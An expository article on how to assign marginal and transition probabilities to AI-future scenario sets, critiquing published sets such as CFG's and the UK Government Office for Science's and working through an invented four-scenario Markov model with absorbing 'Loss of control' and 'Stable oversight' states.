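# Marginal and conditional probabilities in scenario trees for AI futures

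## What a scenario must be before it can have a probability

A scenario is a description of how the future might go. Defence planners, energy companies and climate scientists have long used sets of scenarios, and in the past few years governments, think tanks and researchers have written them about artificial intelligence (AI). A typical set has three to ten scenarios, ranging from one where technical progress levels off to one where machines are beyond human control.

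Forecasters can attach two kinds of probability to such a set. A marginal probability is the chance, seen from today, that the world will be in a given scenario at a given date, by whatever route. An example is "There is a 20% chance of a slowdown in AI development in 2030." A transition probability is the chance that the world will be in a given scenario at the next date, given the scenario it is in now, as in "If developers are racing this year, there is a 10% chance of a slowdown next year." Neither probability means much unless the scenarios have a certain form, which most published AI scenarios lack.

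### What people call a scenario

Sometimes "scenario" means a detailed story. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains ten of them. In "A bright winter", a fictional company called FrontierAI finishes a huge training run in mid-2027, but the resulting agent is only modestly better. Its chief executive lets slip a mention of a new "AI winter", AI stocks plunge, and by 2029 people see AI as one more tool.

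Sometimes "scenario" means a whole class of futures. *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes a world called "AI-Fizzle", in which AI progress stalls fairly soon. "A bright winter" and many other stories would fit that description.

"Scenario" can also mean a state of the world at a given date. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses three such scenarios in its survey: slow, moderate and rapid levels of AI capability that the world might have reached by 2030. The word can also mean a path, which includes everything that happens on the way. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a scenario is a path through 2030 for five quantities, among them the mass of tasks that AI affects and the share of AI use that replaces labour instead of assisting it, together with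 two frictions in the labour market.

For probabilities, the cleanest usage is to keep "scenario" for the state of the world at a date and "path" for a sequence of such states. A detailed story is the worst thing to put a number on, because almost every added detail makes it less likely. The rule for two events A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A happens. That factor is at most 1, so "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, and it is less probable unless A makes B certain. Take a story with ten details and suppose that each has an 80% chance given all the ones before it. Every step sounds likely. The whole story has a chance of 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%.

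Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a whole class of scenarios because one story in it seems far-fetched. Aaronson and Barak illustrate their extinction scenario, "Paperclipalypse", with an AI that has one strong and oddly specific goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, objected in a comment on the essay that the danger does not depend on such a goal. He compared the argument to a dog in a burning house reasoning that the fire is unlikely to approach from exactly 12.7 degrees north. Barak replied that he and Aaronson had meant the specific goal as the canonical picture, not the only route to extinction. That is fair, but Yudkowsky's general point still holds. A reader on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, similarly complained that the essay names each category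 after its supposedly most typical member, with members picked to lie far apart. The typical member would have a tiny probability, even if the category as a whole did not.

### Four conditions

For a set of scenarios to carry probabilities that sum to one, it has to meet four conditions:

- **Exclusive.** The world cannot be in two of the scenarios at once.
- **Exhaustive.** Whatever happens, the world is in one of them.
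- **Dated.** Each scenario describes the world at a stated time. The same world can be in a race in 2027 and in a slowdown in 2029.
- **Recognisable.** When the date comes, people who disagree about much else can agree on which scenario has occurred.

When two scenarios overlap, adding their probabilities counts the futures they share twice. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to "rapid progress by 2030" and 30% to "an international agreement by 2030", and thinks there is a 15% chance of both. Adding the first two figures gives 70%, but the chance of at least one is 40 + 30 − 15 = 55%. The remaining 45%, in which neither happens, has no scenario label.

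Percentages that add up to 100 don't show that a set of scenarios meets the requirements for having probabilities. Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities to their five worlds, and they warn that the future may be a mixture or something outside the list, and that humanity could move from one world to another. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, turned the list into a question, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), and added the missing date, 1 January 2050. In one snapshot, 230 forecasters gave 11.8% to AI-Fizzle, 27.1% to Futurama (a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, mostly for the good), 24.7% to AI-Dystopia (the same technology, with bad results), 20% to Singularia (benevolent superintelligence) and 16.5% to Paperclipalypse, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. But Aaronson and Barak say that some people might describe as Futurama the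 same future that others describe as AI-Dystopia. So 51.8% of the probability went to two scenarios that observers in 2050 could label either way, depending on their politics.

### Two published sets

The UK government's scenarios fail the test by design. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for 2030: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The office says that these are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that the real future will include elements of each and could pass from one into others. Transition probabilities can describe that movement, but because the scenarios overlap and leave out other possible futures, their probabilities cannot be expected to sum to one.

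The gaps come from how the office built the set. For the original 2023 version, it combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, into 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent and implausible ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five most probable. The 2026 version scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, which allows 15,625 profiles, and the scenarios occupy five of them. Slow Burn, for example, scores 1 on capability and 4 on security, but the set doesn't specify how to classify a world that scores 2 and 3.

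The office leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government so that departments can test policies against the scenarios. A probability for Take-Off as written would therefore be conditional on the UK government not intervening, rather than the marginal probability of Take-Off.

One layer of the UK work comes much closer to a usable set. The office groups its scenarios under three capability trajectories, in which AI by 2030 outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. A forecaster could assign probabilities to these three if the cut-offs between them were sharp.

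CFG started with a set that had nearly the right form, then abandoned it. Its account of its method lists nine yes-or-no parameters, most with thresholds. For instance, "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, and a "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement" needs at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China. The nine parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and at any fixed date the world is in exactly one of them. The thresholds also make most of the combinations recognisable, but not all, because CFG's list defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, while its discussion of the combinations defines it as one year or more.

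The team then discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It dropped the combination of powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and no large-scale misuse because, it says, misuse matters more to policymakers, not because that future is unlikely. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios for officials to read, but it leaves out an unknown share of the total probability.

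CFG's final set has five scenarios with two endings each. The Plateau scenario splits in mid-2027, depending on the result of FrontierAI's training run. If the run disappoints, "A bright winter" follows. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open model, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking leads to "Decentralised mayhem". Neither ending covers a world in which the run succeeds and the safeguards hold. One Plateau ending stops in early 2029 and the other in mid-2029, while "Loss of Control" runs into 2032, so there is no common date at which to check which of the ten endings has come true.

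A best-match rule is an easy fix for sets like these. It assigns every possible world to the closest scenario, which makes any list exhaustive and, apart from ties, exclusive. Karger and colleagues used such a rule. They told respondents that AI might advance slowly in some capabilities and fast in others, and asked which scenario best represented their views on balance. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, splits this into 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid, which leaves about 39% for slow.

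However, "the world is closest to the rapid scenario" is a weaker claim than "the rapid scenario happens". Yarrow Bouchard (2025) raised this problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, about an earlier survey with much the same three scenarios. Respondents could not choose "none of these", and even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress, such as AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. A co-author of the survey replied that the best match covers worlds slower than "slow" and faster than "rapid" and that a longer list would tire respondents, but agreed that the paper should state this qualification. Progress has since made the gap below "slow" matter less. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that by February 2026 leading models could complete 12-hour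 software tasks about half the time. But a world far beyond the rapid description would still count as "rapid".

### Should scenarios have probabilities at all?

Many scenario writers choose not to assign probabilities. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside its scope because, in its view, deep uncertainty means that even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and calculating probabilities does not resolve it. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, so that policymakers would take each future seriously instead of asking which one to bet on. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities because they want to make it possible to compare the consequences of different assumptions.

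In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) appeal to military practice. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and plan for those. Sarma and colleagues also point out that AGI forecasting has few resolved forecasts against which to check its probabilities.

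The case for giving scenarios probabilities is older in climate research, where the standard scenarios usually come without them. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), in *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, argue that investors and regulators cannot value assets or manage risk with a set of narratives that all look equally plausible. They estimate probabilities in two ways. One infers how aggressive climate policy will be from economists' estimates of the social cost of carbon. The other uses the principle of maximum entropy, which chooses the least committal distribution that fits the known constraints. They get a median warming of about 2.8 to 2.9°C by the end of the century and a 35 to 40% chance of more than 3°C. They find the most extreme of the widely used emissions scenarios improbable but still recommend it for stress tests. So people can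 give a scenario a low probability and still use it, although much of CFG's fear was that they would discard it.

Scenarios without numbers still involve judgements of probability. Calling a combination "plausible" is a coarse judgement of this kind, and both the UK office and CFG used it to discard combinations. The UK office also writes that AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030. A minister who divides a budget between preparing for Slow Burn and Take-Off is weighting the two scenarios, knowingly or not.

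On balance, it is right to publish these particular sets without probabilities, mainly because the scenarios in them overlap and leave gaps, so no one could honestly divide probability among them. The depth of the uncertainty is a weaker reason, since a probability is itself a measure of uncertainty. The sets still work for stress tests, but deciding how much to spend on each danger requires a different set.

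### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

Once a set of scenarios has the right form, the rest is simple arithmetic. In a simplified version of CFG's fork, with invented numbers, a large training run has a 30% chance of succeeding and a 70% chance of disappointing. The chance of a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks within two years is 60% if the run succeeds and 10% if it disappoints.

| | Wave of attacks | No wave | Total |
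|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Run disappoints | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells are joint probabilities, the chances that two things both happen. For example, the chance of a successful run and a wave of attacks is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The totals are called marginal probabilities because they are in the margins of the table. The 60% and the 10% are conditional probabilities, which you can recover by dividing a joint probability by a marginal one, as in 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60. Swapping the two events in a conditional probability generally changes its value. The chance of attacks given a successful run is 60%, but the chance of a successful run given attacks is 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%.

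The total for attacks follows from the law of total probability. If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are exclusive and exhaustive, then

P(B) = P(B | A₁) P(A₁) + P(B | A₂) P(A₂) + … + P(B | Aₙ) P(Aₙ).

Here that is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.25. A forecaster who wrote a scenario only for the successful run, because it made the better story, would get 0.18 and miss the other 7 percentage points.

The same numbers fit on a scenario tree, a diagram of possible paths. Each point in the tree is a node, and each line leading out of a node is a branch. The first node is today, and it has one branch for success and one for disappointment. Each of these leads to a node with two more branches, one for attacks and one for no attacks. A path runs from the first node to one of the four ends. A branch probability is the chance of taking a branch given everything that has happened up to its node. Multiplying the branch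 probabilities along a path gives the path probability, which here is one of the four inner cells of the table. Every node after the first has exactly one predecessor, so each node represents the whole sequence of events leading to it. "Wave of attacks" therefore appears at two ends of the tree, and its marginal probability is the sum of those two path probabilities.

### A four-scenario example

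A scenario tree grows quickly when the world can change every year, so a small model in which the same few scenarios recur is useful. The model here is invented for illustration and is not a forecast. At the end of each year, the world is in exactly one of four scenarios. In Competition, developers race to build more capable AI. In Slowdown, they have agreed to hold back. In Loss of control, AI systems act beyond human power to correct them. In Stable oversight, humans have secured lasting control over AI. The world starts in Competition. Loss of control and Stable oversight are absorbing, meaning the world never leaves them once it enters. The world can leave Slowdown, because the agreement can collapse and the race can resume.

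The model assumes that the four conditions are met, but real institutions would have to work to meet each of them. "Lasting" control is especially hard to judge, because an observer at the end of a given year might be unable to tell Stable oversight from a Slowdown that is going well so far.

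## The two probabilities and the arithmetic that connects them

The four-scenario example starts in Competition. The only numbers it needs are the chances of moving out of Competition and out of Slowdown within a year. Every other probability in the example can be calculated from the starting point and these chances by multiplying, adding and sometimes dividing.

### Definitions

Write Xₜ for the scenario that the world is in at the end of year t, with X₀ for today's. The marginal probability of scenario j in year t is

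mₜ(j) = P(Xₜ = j).

The transition probability from scenario i to scenario j is

T(i, j) = P(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i).

The two scenarios can be the same, so T(Slowdown, Slowdown) is the chance that a world in Slowdown at the end of one year is also in Slowdown at the end of the next.

In the example, the transition probabilities are the same every year:

| This year | Competition next year | Slowdown next year | Loss of control next year | Stable oversight next year |
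|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Slowdown | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stable oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the world must be in one of the scenarios next year. The columns don't have to add up to 1, because the entries in a column are probabilities under four different conditions. The Loss of control column, for example, adds up to 1.12. Each of the two absorbing scenarios has a 1 where its own row and column meet, which is how LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* defines an absorbing state.

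Medical statisticians, who follow patients through states such as remission, relapse and death, call the marginal a "state occupation probability". Vilsmeier, Schmeller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* that it equals the transition probability from the start when every patient begins in the same state. Likewise, the world in the four-scenario example certainly starts in Competition, so the marginals for year 1 are the Competition row of the table. In that sense a marginal probability is also conditional on everything the forecaster knows today, but not on what happens afterwards.

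A transition probability also needs a time step. QuantEcon's *Markov Chains*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, uses the economist James Hamilton's estimates from US unemployment data. In these estimates, an economy in mild recession has a 14.5% chance of being in normal growth one month later and a 25.4% chance of being there after two months. Doubling the monthly figure gives 29%, which is too high, mostly because an economy that recovers in the first month can't recover again in the second. "A 10% chance of moving from Competition to Loss of control" is therefore incomplete without a period such as "within a year".

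### The forward rule

The two kinds of probability are connected by one formula:

mₜ₊₁(j) = Σᵢ mₜ(i) × T(i, j).

Next year's marginal probability of a scenario is a sum over the scenarios the world could be in this year. Each term is the probability that the world is in one of those scenarios, multiplied by the probability of moving from it to the scenario of interest. QuantEcon derives this from the law of total probability, with this year's scenarios as the mutually exclusive and exhaustive cases.

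A hospital ward is a good first example because it has the same structure as the AI case. Hazard, Kaier and colleagues (2020), in *Joint analysis of duration of ventilation, length of intensive care, and mortality*, analysed 24 Covid-19 patients in intensive care around Seattle. Patients could go on and off a ventilator repeatedly until they either left intensive care alive or died. Thirteen started without a ventilator and eleven with one. The estimated risk of death by day 28 was 48% for a patient who started without a ventilator and 54% for one who started with it. For the whole group, the risk was (13/24) × 48% + (11/24) × 54%, or about 51%. This is a marginal probability, and it is not the estimated risk for either kind of patient.

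In the four-scenario example, the first real calculation comes in year 2. The world can be in Competition at the end of year 2 because it stayed there or because a slowdown collapsed:

- Competition: 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.52
- Slowdown: 0.70 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.195
- Loss of control: 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.173
- Stable oversight: 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.112

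Applying the same rule to these four numbers gives year 3.

| End of year | Competition | Slowdown | Loss of control | Stable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.403 | 0.195 | 0.2289 | 0.1731 |

The marginal probability of Slowdown is 19.5% in both year 2 and year 3, even though a world in Slowdown has a 40% chance of leaving it within the year. The marginal stays the same because entries happen to equal exits that year, not because slowdowns are particularly persistent. During year 3, 0.52 × 0.15 = 0.078 of the probability moves from Competition into Slowdown, and 0.195 × 0.40 = 0.078 moves out. In 10,000 imaginary runs of the model, about 1,950 would be in Slowdown at the end of each of the two years, but 780 of those in Slowdown at the end of year 3 would have entered during that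 year. The marginal drops to 17.7% in year 4 and then shrinks towards zero, since every world in this model eventually reaches one of the two absorbing scenarios.

To find the probabilities t years ahead, the modeller applies the rule t times, which is the same as multiplying the starting probabilities by the t-th power of the transition table. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses this formula to model systems that pass through states such as normal operation, minor failure, major failure and repair. To represent introducing AI into such a system, the modeller changes the affected rows or columns of the table, or adds new kinds of failure as states, and repeats the calculation.

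This arithmetic doesn't help find the transition probabilities. Hazard and colleagues could count how often patients moved between states, but with 24 patients, their estimates of the risk of death still had standard errors of more than 10 percentage points. AI forecasters have no earlier runs of the world from which to count transitions. Scenario planners have tried to get the probabilities from expert judgement instead. In *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023) built 27 scenarios by combining three levels each of population, income and education. They started with experts' scores for how strongly each level of one factor encourages or discourages each level of the others, then tried several rules for turning the scores into transition probabilities.

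With three of the rules, the scenario of low population, high income and high education had at least a 95% chance of persisting from one step to the next. With a fourth rule, applied to the same expert scores, the chance was 15%. Much of a full table of transition probabilities can therefore come from the conversion formula, even if the table looks like a summary of what experts believe. A full table is also large, with 729 entries for 27 scenarios, compared with the eight used in the four-scenario example.

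### Updating when a year has passed

Suppose that year 1 ends and the world is in Slowdown. The forecaster now starts from the Slowdown row, which gives the probabilities for year 2 directly, and applies the forward rule once more to get year 3. The chance of Competition in year 3, for instance, becomes 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.26. Doing this for every possible result of year 1 gives four different forecasts for year 3:

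| Scenario in year 1 | Chance of this today | Competition in year 3 | Slowdown in year 3 | Loss of control in year 3 | Stable oversight in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.112 |
| Slowdown | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.052 | 0.298 |
| Loss of control | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stable oversight | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Today's forecast for year 3 is the average of these four, weighted by how likely each one is. For Loss of control, that is 0.70 × 0.173 + 0.15 × 0.052 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.2289, as before.

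In the Loss of control column, the forecast starts at 22.9% and falls to 17.3% if the race goes on for a year, even though racing is the dangerous condition in this model. It falls because the world has got through one of its three years of exposure, and the 10% chance of disaster in that year has gone. A forecaster whose probability of catastrophe by a fixed date falls after an uneventful year hasn't necessarily become more optimistic about anything. Finding out whether she has requires comparing her transition probabilities before and after that year.

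The table assumes that a slowdown that has lasted a year behaves like any other slowdown, which is the Markov assumption. If history matters, these updated forecasts could be wrong, but a single step of the forward rule still holds because it is the law of total probability.

A forecaster may also be unsure which scenario the world is in now. QuantEcon describes this problem in economics, where statistics for the current month arrive only at its end, and solves it by applying the same rule to a guess about the present. Suppose developers have announced a slowdown, and an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that they are really holding back and an 80% chance that the race continues. The rule then gives her probabilities for next year of 0.60 for Competition, 0.24 for Slowdown, 0.084 for Loss of control and 0.076 for Stable oversight.

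### Being in a scenario and ever having been in it

The world has a 19.5% chance of being in Slowdown at the end of year 3 and a 32.85% chance of being in Slowdown at the end of at least one of the three years. The larger number is the sum of the chances of entering Slowdown for the first time in each year. That chance is 0.15 for year 1. For year 2 it is 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105, because the world must first spend a year in Competition. For year 3 it is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.0735, because the world must first spend two years there.

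The difference of 13.35 percentage points consists of worlds that entered a slowdown and later left it. Of those points, 6 are back in Competition by the end of year 3, 6.36 are in Stable oversight and 0.99 are in Loss of control.

Adding the three marginals gives 0.15 + 0.195 + 0.195 = 0.54, which is the average number of year-ends, out of three, that the world spends in Slowdown. It is not the probability that a slowdown happens at some point, because it counts a slowdown that lasts three years three times. Hazard and colleagues use the same kind of sum in continuous time to plan ventilator capacity. They add up the probability of being on a ventilator over the first 28 days and get an expected 8 days per patient.

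Over longer periods, the two quantities diverge. In the example, the chance that the world has a slowdown at some point is 50%, because a world in Competition has a 0.30 chance of leaving it in any year and half of that probability goes to Slowdown. But the marginal probability of Slowdown goes to zero.

Vilsmeier and colleagues deal with a medical version of this problem. After a stem cell transplant, some patients develop chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. The disease can clear up and come back, so an analysis that stops at the first episode misses part of the illness. The standard survival curve is also unsuitable because it can only go down, while the chance that a patient is alive, in remission and free of the disease can fall and then rise again as patients recover.

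For an absorbing scenario, the chance of being in it in a given year equals the chance of having entered it by then. A world that enters Loss of control stays there, so both chances are 22.89% for year 3. This may be why people who mostly think about extinction stop saying which one they mean. That is harmless for extinction, but it causes confusion when the subject is a pause, a treaty or a recession, which can end.

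The wording of a question affects which probability forecasters estimate. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) asked seven of its members for the chance that various catastrophes would kill more than a million people "in any one year, in any of the next 10 years". This is clearly an "ever" question. The question "Will there be an international pause on AI training in 2030?" is ambiguous. Some forecasters would give the chance that a pause is in force on the last day of the year, and others the chance that one is in force on at least one day that year.

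### Yearly chance and cumulative chance

Hydrologists have long struggled with this confusion over the "100-year flood", which is a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. As USGS's *100 year flood* explains, people take the name to mean that after one such flood there won't be another for 99 years, but the chance the next year is still 1%. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat 1% as negligible. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* puts the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage at 26%. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly chance and n is the number of years, and it requires p to stay the same whatever happened in earlier years.

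Earlier research reviewed in *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) found that people on average underestimate risks that build up in this way, though the average may combine many people who underestimate them badly with others who slightly overestimate them. The arithmetic is difficult even for specialists. In their own experiment, just before Thanksgiving 2020, Fansher and colleagues told participants that if 4% of a community has Covid-19, a dinner for ten carries a 40% risk. That figure is ten times 4%, but if the guests' infections are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is infected is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 33.5%.

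In the four-scenario example, the formula with p = 10% gives a 27.1% chance of Loss of control within three years. The model's answer is 22.9%, because 10% applies only while the world is in Competition, and some of the probability has moved to safer places. Someone who asks for "the chance of Loss of control in year 3" could reasonably get any of these answers:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
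|---|---|---|
| It has happened by the end of year 3 | marginal | 22.9% |
| It happens during year 3, seen from today | 0.2289 − 0.173 | 5.6% |
| It happens during year 3, if the world is still in Competition or Slowdown at the end of year 2 | 0.0559 / 0.715 | 7.8% |
| It happens during year 3, if the world is in Competition at the end of year 2 | transition probability | 10% |
| It happens during year 3, if the world is in Slowdown at the end of year 2 | transition probability | 2% |

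Statisticians would call the 7.8% the overall hazard, the risk per year among worlds that are still undecided. It was 10% in year 1 and 8.6% in year 2. The average risk fell because more of the undecided worlds were in Slowdown, where the risk is lower: 27% at the end of year 2, compared with 18% a year earlier. The transition table has not changed, so the decline does not mean that competition is becoming safer.

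### The eventual chance

Cumulative chances have a limit. Let a be the chance that a world now in Competition ever ends up in Loss of control, and b the same chance for a world now in Slowdown. After one year, the world is either already there, or in Competition or Slowdown with its chances reset to a or b, or safe for good. So

a = 0.10 + 0.70a + 0.15b

b = 0.02 + 0.20a + 0.60b.

The solution is a = 47.8% and b = 28.9%. In this model the world cannot stay undecided forever, so the chances of Stable oversight are the remaining 52.2% and 71.1%.

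Loss of control within the next year is five times as likely from Competition as from Slowdown (10% against 2%), but in the long run it is only about 1.7 times as likely. This is because slowdowns in the example often collapse, and a world that returns to Competition faces the higher risk again. These collapses account for most of Slowdown's eventual 28.9% risk. If they never led to loss of control, the figure would be 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%. Both kinds of figure are needed, because the yearly ones alone make a slowdown look safer than it is in this model, and the eventual ones don't show how much it delays loss of control.

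The eventual chance also depends heavily on the assumption that the table never changes. Worlds that start in Competition take about six years on average to reach an absorbing scenario, and some take far longer. A single year's transition probabilities may well not hold for that long, especially for a technology that changes this fast.

### The reverse conditional

Historians and analysts often want the probability of last year's scenario given this year's. For example, they might ask how likely it is that the world was in Slowdown at the end of year 2, given that it is in Stable oversight at the end of year 3.

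The chance of Slowdown in year 2 followed by Stable oversight in year 3 is 0.195 × 0.18 = 0.0351. The total chance of Stable oversight in year 3 is 0.1731. So if the world is in Stable oversight in year 3, the chance that it was in Slowdown in year 2 is 0.0351 / 0.1731 = 20.3%. The chance that it was already in Stable oversight in year 2 is 64.7%, and the chance that it came from Competition is 15%.

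The reverse probability of 20.3% is close to the forward probability of 18% only by chance. One year earlier, the reverse probability is 0.027 / 0.112 = 24.1%, while the forward probability is still 18%. A reverse conditional depends on how probable each scenario was in the previous year, so it changes with the marginals even when the transition probabilities are fixed.

Among the worlds that entered Stable oversight during year 3, 57% came from Slowdown, even though a world at the end of year 2 was more than twice as likely to be in Competition. Only a fifth of all worlds with Stable oversight at the end of year 3 were in Slowdown a year earlier, but that share doesn't show that slowdowns contribute little, because most of the other worlds had already secured oversight by then.

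### Trees and merged diagrams

All of these numbers also fit on a scenario tree. *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints* (Bruneel, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2026) gives every node in such a tree a probability, and the probabilities at each date add up to 1. Each node stands for a whole history, so "Slowdown in year 2" is two nodes in the four-scenario tree. One is for worlds that were in Competition in year 1 and has probability 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105. The other is for worlds that were already in Slowdown and has probability 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09.

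If a forecaster publishes the probability of every node in a true tree like this one, readers can calculate the branch probabilities by dividing each node's probability by its predecessor's. For example, the chance of going from Competition to Slowdown is 0.105 / 0.70 = 0.15. The division works because every path to a node goes through its one predecessor. It also works over several steps. The path from Competition in year 1 to Slowdown in year 2 to Stable oversight in year 3 has a probability of 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.18 = 0.0189, so the chance of the last two steps given the first is 0.0189 / 0.70 = 0.027.

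Scenario trees grow quickly. This one has 4 nodes in year 1, 10 in year 2, 22 in year 3 and 3,070 in year 10, even though worlds in the two absorbing scenarios stop branching. To limit the size, people merge the nodes that stand for the same scenario in the same year, which leaves four per year however long the forecast runs. Kirui, Pflug and Pichler (2020), in *New Algorithms And Fast Implementations To Approximate Stochastic Processes*, call the result a lattice, or a "recombining tree". The second name is misleading because a node can now have several predecessors, so the diagram is no longer a tree in the sense used here.

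After merging, Slowdown in year 2 is a single node with a probability of 0.195 and two predecessors. Dividing by the probability of Competition in year 1 gives 0.195 / 0.70 = 0.279, which is nearly twice the correct transition probability but plausible enough that the mistake is easy to miss. Dividing by the probability of Slowdown in year 1 gives 0.195 / 0.15 = 1.3, which is clearly wrong because a probability cannot exceed 1.

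Writing a joint probability on each arrow lets readers calculate conditional probabilities in both directions. If the arrow from Competition in year 1 to Slowdown in year 2 carries 0.105 and the arrow from Slowdown to Slowdown carries 0.09, dividing each by the probability of its starting node gives the transition probabilities, 0.15 and 0.60. Dividing 0.105 by the probability of the ending node, 0.195, gives the reverse conditional, a 53.8% chance that a world in Slowdown in year 2 was in Competition the year before. Readers can't calculate these conditionals from the node probabilities alone, because different transition probabilities can lead to the same marginals.

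Merging does not affect the marginals under the Markov assumption, but it can discard information that a decision-maker needs. Kirui and colleagues give the example of financial contracts whose value depends on the path a price has taken. An investor in such contracts needs the full tree even if the price's next move depends only on its current value. A decision-maker would also need the full tree for an AI treaty that imposed emergency limits after two consecutive years of Competition. The merged diagram gives Competition a probability of 0.52 in year 2, but the limits would apply only in worlds that also had Competition in year 1, which account for 0.49 in the tree. The other 0.03 belongs to worlds where a slowdown had just collapsed.

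## Why a forecaster may need to state both

Different transition probabilities can produce the same marginals, so a forecaster who publishes only marginals leaves readers guessing how the world gets from one date to the next. Readers also can't calculate marginals from transitions unless the forecaster says where the world starts. This is a reason to publish both, since people who use forecasts need marginals for some decisions and transitions for others.

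### Marginals do not determine transitions

Suppose there are only two scenarios, Competition and Slowdown. A forecaster gives Competition 60% and Slowdown 40% in 2028, and the same figures for 2030. At least three very different beliefs fit these numbers:

- **No switching.** Whichever scenario the world is in in 2028, it is still there in 2030.
- **Independence.** The scenario in 2028 has no bearing on the scenario in 2030.
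- **Every slowdown ends.** A world in Slowdown in 2028 is always back in Competition by 2030, and two-thirds of the worlds in Competition move to Slowdown. Since 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40, the marginal for Slowdown is again 40%.

| | No switching | Independence | Every slowdown ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown in 2028 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Slowdown in 2030 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Slowdown in 2030, given Slowdown in 2028 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
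| Slowdown in 2030, given Competition in 2028 | 0% | 40% | 66.7% |
| Slowdown at both dates | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Slowdown at one date or both | 40% | 64% | 80% |

A minister who reads "40% in 2028, 40% in 2030" can't tell whether the forecast describes one lasting treaty, which may or may not happen, or short truces that come and go.

Two models with the same marginals and different transitions would be enough to prove the point, but there are infinitely many. Let x be the chance of Slowdown at both dates. The marginals then fix the rest of the joint table:

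| | Slowdown in 2030 | Competition in 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown in 2028 | x | 0.40 − x | 0.40 |
| Competition in 2028 | 0.40 − x | 0.20 + x | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

No cell can be negative, so x can be any value from 0 to 0.40. The chance that a slowdown lasts is x / 0.40, and the chance that Competition turns into Slowdown is (0.40 − x) / 0.60.

For any two events with probabilities a and b, the chance of both is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because two events can't happen together more often than either one happens. The lower bound holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess.

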